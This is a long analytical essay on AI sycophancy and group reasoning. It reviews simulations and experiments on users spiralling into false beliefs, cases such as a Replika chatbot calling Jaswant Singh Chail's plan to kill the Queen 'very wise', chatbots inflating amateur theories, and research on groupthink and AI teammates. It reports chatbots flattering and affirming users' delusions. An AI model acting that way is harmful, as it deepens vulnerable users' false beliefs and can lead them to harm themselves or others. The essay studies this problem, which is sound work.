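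The second remedy is to warn the user. The informed user knows exactly how sycophantic replies work but not how often they occur, and estimates the chatbot's sycophancy and the safety of vaccines together. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. They declined from 0.6 upwards because the user could easily detect so much agreement. As in the yes-man calculation, a moderately sycophantic chatbot is more dangerous to a wary user than an extremely sycophantic one, because it is informative often enough to earn some trust.

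Combining the remedies did not eliminate the problem either. An informed user did worse with a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth than with one that also made things up, probably because selecting true facts leaves fewer statistical traces. The paper compares this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

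The simulation shows that a user can spiral into a false belief without reasoning irrationally, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. The simulated user hears nothing from friends, doctors or books for 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put sycophancy in leading models at 50% to 70%, but only as a rough guide to π, the share of biased replies in a conversation, because benchmark scores don't measure that share in real conversations.

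Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add outside evidence to a related model. They define the strength of the loop, *a*, as the product of two quantities: how strongly the chatbot echoes the user, and how much the user's liking for flattery affects what they make of the replies. The user's belief, *H*, is measured in log-odds, where 0 means undecided. If the user has no prior tilt to either side, it changes at the rate

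d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*

where *r* describes how readily the user's belief returns to neutral without the chatbot. The function sinh *H* is close to *H* for weak beliefs and grows much faster for strong ones. When *a* is below 2*r*, a slight leaning fades away. Above that threshold it grows until it settles at a firm conviction, in whichever direction it started. With *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, for instance, the belief settles at about 90%. Strong and genuine outside evidence can still reverse it.

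Nobody has measured these quantities in real people, so the threshold's value in practice is unknown. The useful part is that the two quantities are multiplied, so if either is zero, the loop has no strength.

### Guessing a rule with a chatbot's help

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar prediction on real people. They adapted a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason asked participants to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. Most people guessed something like "even numbers that go up by two" and tried further sequences that fitted their guess, such as 8-10-12. Wason's rule was "increasing numbers", so those sequences fitted it too and couldn't show participants that their guess was wrong.

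In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences. In each of three rounds, the 557 participants saw a sequence, stated their guess at the rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Hidden instructions to the chatbot determined which sequences they saw.

| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
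|---|---|---|
| Showed sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Ran the game with no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Showed sequences that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Showed random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

People did about as badly with the default chatbot as with the one told to confirm every guess. Random sequences helped five times as many people find the rule, mainly because a sequence like 2-8-14 soon rules out "goes up by two". The large fall in confidence among people shown random sequences was healthy, since most of them still had the wrong rule at the end.

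Batista and Griffiths also give a mathematical argument for this pattern. Suppose 70 of 100 people favour one explanation and 30 favour another, in line with the limited evidence they have. If a chatbot gives each person examples generated from their own explanation, and they treat these as independent evidence, the split stays at 70 to 30 on average, so the group learns nothing about which explanation is right. But each person keeps seeing confirming examples and becomes increasingly certain.

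The experiment has weaknesses. The difference in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots was not statistically significant, so the evidence comes mostly from the random sequences. In the random-sequence group, 16.1% of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those with the confirming chatbot. The task took about five minutes and nothing important depended on it.

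It is also unclear whether flattery was to blame. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to praise them enthusiastically, and 11.8% of them found the rule, no worse than with the default chatbot. The default chatbot may have treated a participant's guess as a request for examples that fit it. Either way, a polite and entirely truthful assistant can mislead users through its choice of examples, and removing the compliments would not help.

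### Do real conversations make people more extreme?

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an earlier series of experiments, with 1,401 participants in total, on a loop that runs from people to AI and back to other people. Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these answers then classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

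New participants judged each group of faces, saw the network's answer and had the chance to change their own. Before they encountered the network, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. During the interaction this rose to an average of 56.3%, reaching 61.4% in the last block. These figures count only their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that group, so they had learned the bias rather than just copied it. In a parallel chain made up only of people, the bias did not grow.

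Glickman and Sharot identify two reasons for the difference. The network exaggerated the slight bias in noisy data because leaning towards the more common answer improved its predictions. People also trusted the AI more than they trusted another person, changing their answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with them but only 11.3% when a person did. When the researchers labelled human answers as an AI's, people changed theirs 31.8% of the time, so the label alone had a large effect.

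This network gave everyone the same answer and pulled people towards its bias partly by disagreeing with them, so it was not sycophantic. The researchers also did not retrain the network on people's more biased answers, so they tested only one pass through the loop. Their work is good evidence that people absorb an AI's errors, often without realising it. In another experiment, participants underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them. Encouragingly, an accurate algorithm made people's own judgements more accurate.

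*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against the fear that sycophantic advice makes people more extreme. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting share prices and dividing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. If chatbots push people further in the direction they already lean, participants who lean opposite ways should end up further apart with a chatbot than without one.

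The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the two camps 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The more sycophantic version also brought them closer, but by less, and it did not drive people significantly further apart than no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% had expected the opposite. When a decision had a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot also made people somewhat more accurate.

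Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery and discount it, so they still learn the useful information. They think flattery misleads users only when there is more of it than they expect. This fits the finding that people who use AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than others did.

Other studies have different findings, partly because they make different comparisons. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic advice made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone, although they trusted it more. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, that work compared sycophantic AI with an AI instructed to avoid sycophancy, not with people who had no AI. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between more and less sycophantic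 versions in how often people changed their opinions, but users of the accuracy-first version were more likely than users of the default to lose some confidence.

The rule-guessing and decision results are compatible, because slanted advice can still be better than none. Batista and Griffiths's participants depended on the chatbot for all new evidence about the rule, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's could benefit from its information about investing or probability. Neither experiment resembles weeks of private conversation about one idea, so we can infer little from them about how often cases like those of Torres and Brooks occur. But the decision experiment makes it hard to argue that ordinary use usually draws people deeper into false beliefs.

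### Who holds the false belief?

Distributed cognition, the approach from the cockpit example, is another way to describe these cases. Lucy Osler argues in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) that a false belief can be spread across a person and a chatbot they regularly think with. Osler describes two routes to such a "distributed delusion".

In the first, the AI introduces the error. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers invented Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease whose notebook serves as his memory. Osler's version of Otto uses a chatbot that stores past conversations. When he asks it for his favourite places in New York, its list includes a Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art, which doesn't exist. If the chatbot adds a generated picture of him standing there, Otto may form something like a memory of the visit. The error began in the software, but it became a false memory only because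 Otto uses the chatbot as his memory.

In the second route, the user introduces the error and the AI affirms it. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was an assassin of the Sith, an order from the *Star Wars* films. In the weeks before, he had discussed the plan with Sarai, a Replika companion chatbot. Sarai called the plan "very wise" and agreed that Chail was well trained.

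Chail could have written the plan in a diary, but it would not have replied. Osler mainly argues that a chatbot is both a tool for thinking and something that feels like another person. We normally check our sense of reality against other people's reactions, for instance by asking whether they heard the same noise. A chatbot seems to offer this kind of confirmation, but it generally takes the user's account of the world as its starting point. Cults can also confirm a delusion, and larger teams can confirm milder errors, but finding like-minded people takes effort, while a chatbot is always available.

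We can't be sure how much of Chail's conduct this explains. Doctors judged that he was suffering from psychosis, and nobody can know what he would have done without Sarai. Osler notes that people often don't act on delusions and suggests that the chatbot's agreement may have helped turn belief into action, but calls this suggestion speculative.

Osler acknowledges that one can accept most of the argument without believing that a delusion literally extends into a phone. As with the cockpit, we can explain the error without deciding where a mind ends. The central falsehood was Chail's own, so a list of the chatbot's false statements would miss most of what happened between Chail and Sarai.

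### The supposed scientific breakthrough

Amateur research is a common setting for the second route. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm from chatbots. Nine of the logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, on subjects such as faster-than-light travel. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

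We can't estimate from this sample how common such conversations are, because the researchers looked for people who had come to harm. They also used an AI model for the labelling, and its labels matched human judgements about 78% of the time. But the pattern in the simulations does occur in the logs, which record real and very long conversations.

A typical supposed breakthrough combines ideas from several fields, so few people could judge all of it. The user develops it over weeks with one chatbot, which helps with the terminology and tells them the work is important. The user then writes to experts, who receive many such messages and mostly don't answer. This leaves the chatbot as the only source of feedback, and it can readily supply reasons why the experts missed the point.

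AI systems have produced real mathematical results, so a chatbot's help isn't reason enough to dismiss a claim. The user needs checks that would come out differently for a real result and an imaginary one.

A quick first check is to give a written summary to a different model, with no memory of the earlier conversations, and present it as someone else's work. This removes most of the cues about which answer would please the user. The user should decide beforehand how much weight to give the second model's assessment, because an unwelcome one is easy to dismiss afterwards. They should also avoid taking the criticism back to the first chatbot, which may well explain it away. It helps to ask what earlier work exists on the question instead of whether the idea is new. This might have prevented Barreto's mistake over Problem 333.

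The wording of a request also affects how sycophantic the answer is. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes research in which turning a statement into a question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model to avoid it. Ghosh and colleagues propose that the user open several separate conversations and lean slightly in a different direction in each. If the chatbot supplies evidence for whichever side the user leans towards, its support gives little reason to believe either side.

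All these checks rely on language models, and a fresh model can also give unearned praise. A stronger test is to derive a specific prediction that existing theories do not make, write down in advance what result would refute it, and run the experiment. For a mathematical claim, the equivalent test is a complete proof that other people or a computer can verify. Some good science begins without a hypothesis, so an idea that lacks one may still have value, but the chatbot's praise remains the main evidence for it.

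An experiment works where another conversation may not, because its result doesn't depend on what the user hopes to hear. In the ten-reply example, an experiment would be the first piece of evidence with a known value.

### Is a sycophantic chatbot simply a defective product?

Perhaps responsibility is simpler than this. A chatbot that endorses false ideas does its job badly, and its developer made it, so the developer is at fault.

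There are good reasons to hold developers responsible. They choose the training data and decide when a model is ready for release. *Don't Blame The Preferences* concludes that these decisions may matter more for sycophancy than the public's taste for flattery, which weakens the defence that developers merely give people what they want. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that users rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable weakens it too. Users cannot see how sycophantic a model is, and Chandra and colleagues' simulations suggest that even perfect reasoning would not fully protect them. Developers can notice the problem and act on it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

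Moore and colleagues report that two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025 over harms that included delusions and suicide, and that 42 state attorneys general demanded safeguards from chatbot developers in December.

But "defective" fits a chatbot that tells a stranger their untested theory will be worth billions much better than it fits one that reasons sensibly from a false premise it cannot check. Osler gives the example of someone who asks how to recover an inheritance that their mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. The chatbot has no information about the mother or the vault, and an assistant that demanded proof of every such statement would be nearly useless. Less sycophancy would help here, but the model would still lack access to the facts of the user's life.

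The benefits that Conlon and Schwardmann found do not clear developers of responsibility either. A medicine that helps most patients can still need a new formula if it seriously harms a few.

The objection also conflates causing the loop with having a duty to break it. Both parties cause the loop, because it needs a chatbot that echoes and a user who treats the echo as evidence. In Ghosh and colleagues' model, its strength is the product of the two. The user is therefore causally responsible, but only in the thin sense from the first section. Torres's questions were a necessary part of what happened to him, but this does not show that he should have known better.

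Role responsibility depends more on who can act and when. The developer can act before any conversation and for all users at once. Chandra and colleagues recommend that developers reduce sycophancy directly, because stopping false statements is not enough. Developers can also test their models in long conversations, where a slight bias has time to build up. The user, unlike the developer, can leave the conversation and consult an independent source.

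*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) proposes four points at which users can guard against reasoning their way into a false belief. Before starting, they can decide whether they are treating the chatbot as a tool, an adviser or a friend. During the conversation, they can ask for the strongest counterargument, although some models defend their earlier answers when challenged. They can treat repeated rephrasing of the same question as a signal to stop. Before acting on the result, they can get at least one independent check, and more when the stakes are higher.

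This is sensible advice, but most of it depends on the user noticing that something is wrong, and the loop works by making things seem right. Torres and Brooks did notice, but they kept going. A rule the user sets in advance, such as showing the idea to a qualified person before spending money on it, is more likely to hold than a judgement made during an exciting conversation. It would also be a mistake for developers to rely on users as the main safeguard.

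How much we can expect of users also varies. We can't reasonably expect someone with psychosis to test their own delusion. A scientist about to publish is already responsible for testing their claim, whether or not the chatbot was sycophantic, because other people will rely on it. The loop may be the same in both cases and have the same causes, but the duty to break it falls mainly on the developer when the user has psychosis, whereas the scientist shares that duty with the developer.

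A private conversation also has no one like the charity's data officer. Unless the developer monitors the conversation or the user shows it to someone, the first outsider to learn of the false belief may be a person affected when the user acts on it.

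## Does groupthink research apply to teams that use AI?

A person using a chatbot alone has nobody else to object to a claim, but in a team, another member may know that the evidence for it is thin. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for poor group decisions caused by a drive for agreement that suppresses such doubts. Some of what he described can happen in teams that use AI. But his theory did badly in tests, and two serious risks for these teams require no pressure to agree. Members can fail to share what each of them knows, and they can all get the same answer from the same model.

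### Janis's theory

Janis set out the theory in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) and revised it in 1982. He wanted to know why capable advisers had approved a plan as poor as the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961.

Irving Janis considered cohesion the most important condition for groupthink, meaning that members like one another and value belonging to the group. In his view, cohesion can lead to groupthink only if the group is also badly organised, under stress or both. A group is badly organised if, for instance, it has no contact with outsiders, its leader announces a preference early, it lacks a method for weighing options, or its members all have similar backgrounds. Stress can come from an outside threat, a recent failure or a moral dilemma.

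Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members overestimate the group, believing that it cannot fail and that its cause is morally right. They are also closed-minded, explaining away warnings and dismissing opponents as weak, evil or stupid. The other four symptoms push members to conform. Members keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who dissents, and some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the group.

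A group with most of these symptoms should then make predictable mistakes. It considers few alternatives, doesn't examine its own aims or the risks of its favourite option, and doesn't reconsider options it rejected early on. It also searches poorly for information, favours information that supports its choice, and makes no back-up plan.

### How the theory did in tests

Janis mostly studied famous failures, though he also studied successes such as the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. In each case, he knew the outcome when he judged how the group had behaved. Experiments avoid this problem, but researchers ran few of them. Between 1972 and 1998, they published fewer than two dozen studies of groupthink itself.

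Experiments on groupthink supported Janis's claims about leadership more than his claims about cohesion. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, teams proposed more solutions when their leader encouraged discussion, but cohesion made no significant difference. Carrie Leana found in 1985 that members of cohesive groups held back less information than members of other groups, the opposite of what Janis predicted. James Esser's 1998 review also found little support for cohesion as a cause of groupthink.

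Ramon Aldag and Sally Riggs Fuller made a broader criticism in 1993. Groupthink theory assumes that groups mainly exist to make good decisions, that they would do so if groupthink did not interfere, and that seeking agreement is harmful. None of these assumptions is always true. A committee may also need its members to support a decision once they have made it, and seeking some agreement helps with that.

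Janis's symptoms are therefore more useful as a list of separate problems than as a syndrome. If a team mistakes silence for agreement, that is worth fixing, but it is little evidence that the team also looks down on its opponents.

### Discussing what everyone already knows

Research on hidden profiles has held up better than research on groupthink. A hidden profile is a decision in which the group has enough information to find the best option, but no single member does. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the idea in 1985.

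In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) used a task in which a committee chooses one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The best candidate, Gamma, has seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others has four good points and six bad ones.

Each of the three committee members, however, receives only six facts per candidate. All of them know Gamma's three bad points and one of the good ones, and each knows two more good points that the others don't. Each member therefore sees three good points and three bad ones for Gamma, which looks worse than the four good and two bad they see for every rival. Gamma will probably lose if the members vote on their first impressions, but clearly wins if they share all 40 facts.

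Groups often fail to do this. They tend to start by comparing preferences, and if these agree, there seems to be little left to discuss. Members also give more weight to facts that someone else can confirm. Shared facts are also more likely to come up by chance, because more people can mention them. Suppose each of three members has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. The group then has a 78% chance of hearing a fact that all three know, but a 40% chance of hearing one that only a single member knows.

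A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. These groups can miss the best option without anyone suppressing a doubt, because the facts each member has seen favour a worse one.

### Adding an AI teammate

An AI could help with this problem, since it can list all its information without tiring, whether or not anyone confirms it. Zercher and colleagues tested this with 81 teams of students and a chatbot called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5. Some teams had an Alex with all 40 facts, which recommended Gamma. In other teams, Alex replaced the third member and had only that member's facts, so it recommended one of the rivals. The researchers didn't tell the teams how much information Alex had.

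| Team | Chose Gamma | Unshared facts mentioned in discussion | Followed Alex's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, no AI | 28% | 39% | – |
| Three people and an AI with all the facts | 68% | 79% | 79% |
| Two people and an AI with one member's facts | 29% | 58% | 41% |

The AI with all the facts more than doubled the share of correct decisions. A team could get this benefit by giving a model every member's notes before a meeting. But this version of Alex mostly removed the hidden profile by putting all the information in one place. Real teams can rarely do this completely, because some of what members know isn't written down.

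The AI with partial information is closer to most workplace chatbots, and it did not help. Teams that used it talked more than the others and questioned Alex more often. Many of them rightly rejected its recommendation, but they made little use of the true facts it gave them, including two good points about Gamma that neither person knew. All eight teams that chose Gamma had a member who had preferred it from the start. Zercher and colleagues think that people distrusted Alex's facts because nobody else could confirm them. Groups treat a fact that only one human knows in the same way.

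GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would probably give better explanations, but it still could not report facts that nobody had given it. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the teams with the partially informed AI had two people instead of three.

An AI can also affect which subjects a team discusses. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, gave 20 teams of three or four people a 40-minute puzzle and a voice assistant that played recorded hints. Teams talked significantly more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, even though 77% of participants did not regard it as a member of the team. When the hints were useless, teams still picked up the assistant's words for minor parts of the puzzle, but not for the central ones.

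In another experiment by the same researchers, 97 people answered customer complaints with help from a version of ChatGPT set to be either warm or formal. In a later interview with a person, participants used more of the words their own version had shown them than words from the other version. The difference was small, at 0.21 words per remark, or about one extra word in every five remarks. Riedl and colleagues think a written instruction sheet would probably have a similar effect. The effect on attention matters more for hidden profiles, because a team that spends its time on what the AI raised has less time for what only one member knows.

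People in groups may also depend less on an AI than people working alone do. Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 individuals and six teams of four. Everyone received advice from a simulated chatbot that was right on 13 of the puzzles, including the first nine, so that participants would learn to trust it before it made mistakes. The advice helped both individuals and teams perform better, and weaker performers gained the most. Teams relied on it less than individuals did, and discussion with other people helped more than the AI did. Six teams are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that a group can correct an AI's errors as well as spread them.

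### When more communication makes a group worse

Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, gives a reason to be careful about inferring from hidden profiles that groups should simply communicate more. After studying the navigation team of a US Navy ship, he built a computer simulation to find out how patterns of communication affect what a group concludes.

Each member of the simulated group is a small network whose units represent hypotheses, such as "that light is a ship moving away from us". Compatible hypotheses strengthen each other and conflicting ones weaken each other, so the network settles on one consistent interpretation. It then shows a simple form of confirmation bias, because the hypotheses it has settled on support one another and a single contrary observation has little effect.

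The interpretation a network settles on depends on the links between its hypotheses, the evidence it receives and its initial bias. Networks that differ in any of these ways and don't communicate tend to reach different interpretations, so the group covers several possibilities even though each network is biased.

Hutchins then let the networks influence each other and ran the simulation repeatedly, strengthening that influence each time. According to his description, reprinted in the blog post *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence*, the networks quickly settled in groups on one interpretation or another, then responded only a little to new evidence.

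Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a network's own hypotheses hold its interpretation in place with a force of 3, so contrary evidence must be stronger than 3 to change it. If five other networks share that interpretation and each adds a force of 1, the evidence must be stronger than 8. If those five become twice as persuasive, it must be stronger than 13. Evidence usually reaches one member at a time, while all the others hold that member in place, so a group can become more biased than any of its members.

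Hutchins says only that real human communication is "perhaps" rich enough to cause this. But he cites a 1982 study by Buckhout in which witnesses to a crime described the suspect together. Their joint descriptions were more complete than individual ones but also contained significantly more wrong and stereotyped details.

A group's decisions also depend on who communicates with whom. In another reprinted passage, *Communications' Role in Hierarchy*, Hutchins describes a group in which one member decides for everyone. If the others can't reach that member, their interpretations don't affect the decision, as in a ship collision where someone had understood the situation correctly but the person in charge never heard. If the others all report to the decider but not to each other, the decider follows the weight of their separate views. A chatbot that everyone consults before a meeting reverses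 this second pattern, because one source sends similar input to all members while their views are still easy to change.

In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a harsh review of the book, Shalizi argues that these network models "really do nothing for the argument". The complaint is reasonable if we expect to learn about navy crews from the simulation, because networks that reinforce their own beliefs, and then each other's, could hardly have behaved very differently. The simulation shows how a group can go wrong, but we need other evidence to know how often that happens.

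Other models suggest that the result doesn't depend on Hutchins's design. *Collective Cognition*, by Smart, Huynh and colleagues, describes a simulation by Glinton and colleagues in which some agents read unreliable sensors and the rest rely on what their neighbours report. An agent adopts a belief when it is at least 80% sure and then tells its neighbours. In one example with ten agents, the first nine sensor readings convinced only one agent, and the tenth set off a cascade that convinced everyone. The tenth reading had this effect because of its timing, but someone who saw only the last step might think it was unusually strong evidence. In every type of network tested, cascades grew larger as agents gave their neighbours more credibility.

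### Doctors who would rather not stand out

In these simulations, members influence one another's beliefs. People may also follow colleagues they privately disagree with. In the 1840s, about 10% of patients in Ignaz Semmelweis's clinic at the Vienna General Hospital died of childbed fever, compared with 3–4% in the midwives' clinic next door. Semmelweis made the student doctors wash their hands and deaths fell sharply, but other doctors refused to adopt the practice.

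Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, model a community that faces such a choice. Each scientist chooses between two practices, sees how well the chosen one works, and shares the results honestly with neighbours in the network. They all update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They also like to do what their neighbours do, so the value of practice A to a scientist is

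*u* = *k*(*a* − *b*) + *p*

where *p* is the success rate the scientist expects from A, *a* is the number of neighbours who used A in the last round, *b* is the number who used the alternative, and *k* is the strength of the desire to conform.

Suppose a doctor has five colleagues who don't wash their hands, and *k* is 0.01. The doctor correctly believes that 97% of patients survive with hand-washing and 90% without it. Not washing is worth 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95, and washing is worth −0.05 + 0.97 = 0.92, so the doctor doesn't wash, despite knowing that washing saves more patients. If *k* were 0.005, the doctor would wash.

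The larger harm is that colleagues lose evidence that might have changed their minds. In the model, evidence about a practice comes only from people who use it, so a doctor who conforms produces no data on hand-washing. Weatherall and O'Connor find that conformity generally makes a community less likely to reach an accurate consensus, and in some networks can leave it permanently divided.

In a model by Kevin Zollman, conformity often helps. Each agent starts with a private piece of evidence that is usually right, states an opinion, and then adopts the majority view among its neighbours. Following the majority works well in the model because it combines many independent pieces of evidence. Whether conformity is harmful therefore depends partly on whether the people we copy have independent reasons for what they do. When several colleagues have asked the same chatbot, copying the majority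 may mean relying on a single source.

### Which symptoms can occur with an AI in the group?

Janis's symptoms of groupthink describe people who want to belong. A language model has no such need, and no career or friendships to protect, but training can make it agree with its users. The model can also change how the people in the group treat each other. The symptoms that concern information can occur fairly easily in a team with an AI, though those that concern loyalty are less likely.

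Using AI can make a team overconfident. A chatbot may praise the team's plan, and members may feel safe because they think the AI has checked it, much as authors and reviewers each assumed that someone else had verified the invented references. Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic advice made individuals less willing to repair a conflict. A chatbot could similarly reassure a team that asks whether it has treated a supplier fairly.

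Teams that use AI can probably explain away warnings more easily, because a model can write a fluent answer to any objection within seconds. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes a field experiment by Lane and colleagues in which an AI recommended accepting or rejecting proposals. When the AI added written reasons, evaluators followed its recommendations more often, especially the rejections, but became no better at telling its correct judgements from its mistakes.

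Contempt for opponents is the groupthink symptom that fits an AI least well, because a model has no rivals. Teams may instead treat the AI as the outsider. Among Riedl and colleagues' puzzle teams, those with an unhelpful, robotic-sounding assistant showed the strongest cohesion in their choice of pronouns. This is weak evidence because there were only five such teams, but treating the AI as an outsider might also help explain why people in the pilot experiment ignored true facts from Alex.

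In Janis's account, members keep quiet because they fear the group's reaction. A sycophantic model has nothing to fear, but the team may still lose an objection that the model would have raised if asked for criticism. People can also be reluctant to challenge an AI, particularly in a meeting with little time to check its output.

False unanimity is a greater danger, and one experiment suggests how it could develop. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents had to settle on shared descriptions. When agents made up a large part of the group, people still converged on a common description, but they agreed with it less and were less satisfied. Participants resisted wording they thought came from an AI, but less so as they spent more time with the agents. They also preferred wording close to the group's norm, which the agents increasingly determined.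 A weaker model had much less influence because its wording changed from round to round.

Someone who saw only the final description would conclude that the group agreed. The experiment was about what to call things, which often has no right answer, so it doesn't show that people would accept a false claim in the same way. But it does show that agents can exert pressure without threatening or blaming anyone. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave in to their peers' obviously wrong judgements about 30% of the time. A person who works with four agents can easily be in a minority of one, even if all four are copies of the same model.

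An AI can also act as a mindguard without anyone intending it. Janis's mindguards choose to protect the group from bad news, whereas a model that summarises reports may leave out a warning just to shorten the text. *Innovating with Generative AI* gives the example of a model that screens new ideas and has learned from a panel's past decisions. It picks up criteria that the panel never stated and applies them to every idea, so the panel may stop seeing the kinds of ideas it used to undervalue. We can ask a human mindguard why they withheld information, but when the screening model rejects an idea, nobody may have decided to withhold it or had the job of reviewing the rejections.

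### Agreement without pressure

Suppose three analysts have to advise their company on whether to enter a new market. The evening before the meeting, each asks the same chatbot and gets roughly the same answer. In the meeting they find that they agree and take this as a sign that they are right. Nobody kept quiet or put pressure on anyone else.

The blog post *We're All Wrong in the Same Places* reports that a 2026 paper calls this "Invisible Groupthink" because the usual warning signs are missing. In ordinary groupthink, at least one person has a doubt, and a careful leader may notice the hesitation, but here it may be that no one has a doubt. The post describes no experiment on teams, so the mechanism is plausible but its frequency is unknown.

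There is better evidence that models give similar answers. Lennart Meincke, who studies AI and creativity, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* that people get fewer distinct ideas from a chatbot because "they all come from the same underlying distribution". Using different chatbots may not help much. The Decoder reports a study by Jiang, Chai, Li and colleagues in which different models often gave very similar answers to open-ended questions, sometimes with long identical passages. The overlap between DeepSeek-V3 and a model from Qwen was 82%. The researchers suggest that shared training data or similar alignment methods may be the cause, but they haven't established which. Research covered by PsyPost also found that different chatbots give very similar results on certain tests of verbal creativity.

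Similar answers do no harm if they are right, but the blog post also reports the more worrying result that models often make the same mistakes. In a comparison of more than 350 models, when models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and the best models did this more than weaker ones. Asking three different chatbots would therefore protect the analysts less than it seems to.

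The effect on people is less certain. In a 2024 study mentioned in the same post, people who saw AI suggestions produced more varied ideas than people who didn't. According to the post, the variety came from people who used the suggestions as a starting point and then argued with them, which most users probably don't do.

Sycophancy can counteract this convergence. A very sycophantic chatbot will tell analysts who already disagree that each of them is right, which brings them no closer together. Analysts who have no opinion yet will probably all adopt the chatbot's. But people who start out leaning different ways can still converge, as they did with the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. That result was reassuring about extremism, but when members of a group move towards the same source, fewer of them are left to notice where it is wrong.

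When team members agree because they have all read the same AI answer, it isn't groupthink by Janis's definition, because there is no drive for agreement. Encouraging people to speak up, or appointing a devil's advocate, helps when someone has information or a doubt to share. It helps less when nobody has looked beyond that one answer. Sharing a source also makes an error harder to trace to anyone. In a team of three, each analyst can truthfully say that they did their own research and that two colleagues agreed, and it was probably nobody's job to ask where the three opinions had come from.

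### Groups made up of models

Some organisations now have several AI agents discuss a question and treat their agreement as a sign of quality. Shao (2026) compared such groups with human ones in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, using another of Peter Wason's puzzles. Four cards each show a letter or a number, and participants must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people choose the vowel and the even number, but the right choice is the vowel and the odd number, because only those cards could break the rule.

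Shao took 100 groups of people who had discussed the puzzle online and replaced each person with an AI agent that started from that person's first answer. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model, either in an ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons at length before answering. Without these human starting points, the model would have solved the puzzle much better than people do.

About a fifth of the human participants never wrote a message, which makes the human groups look more divided than they were. The fairest comparison therefore uses the 45 groups in which everyone wrote at least one message. Of these, 51.1% ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% when agents replayed the same groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

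Shao also checked whether the groups agreed on the right answer, this time across all 100 groups. Shao repeated the test with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern" on the cards, so that the agents could not recognise the famous puzzle.

| Groups | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| AI agents, chat mode | 54.0% | 32.0% |
| AI agents, reasoning mode | 84.0% | 12.0% |
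| AI agents, chat mode, relabelled cards | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| AI agents, reasoning mode, relabelled cards | 24.7% | 74.0% |

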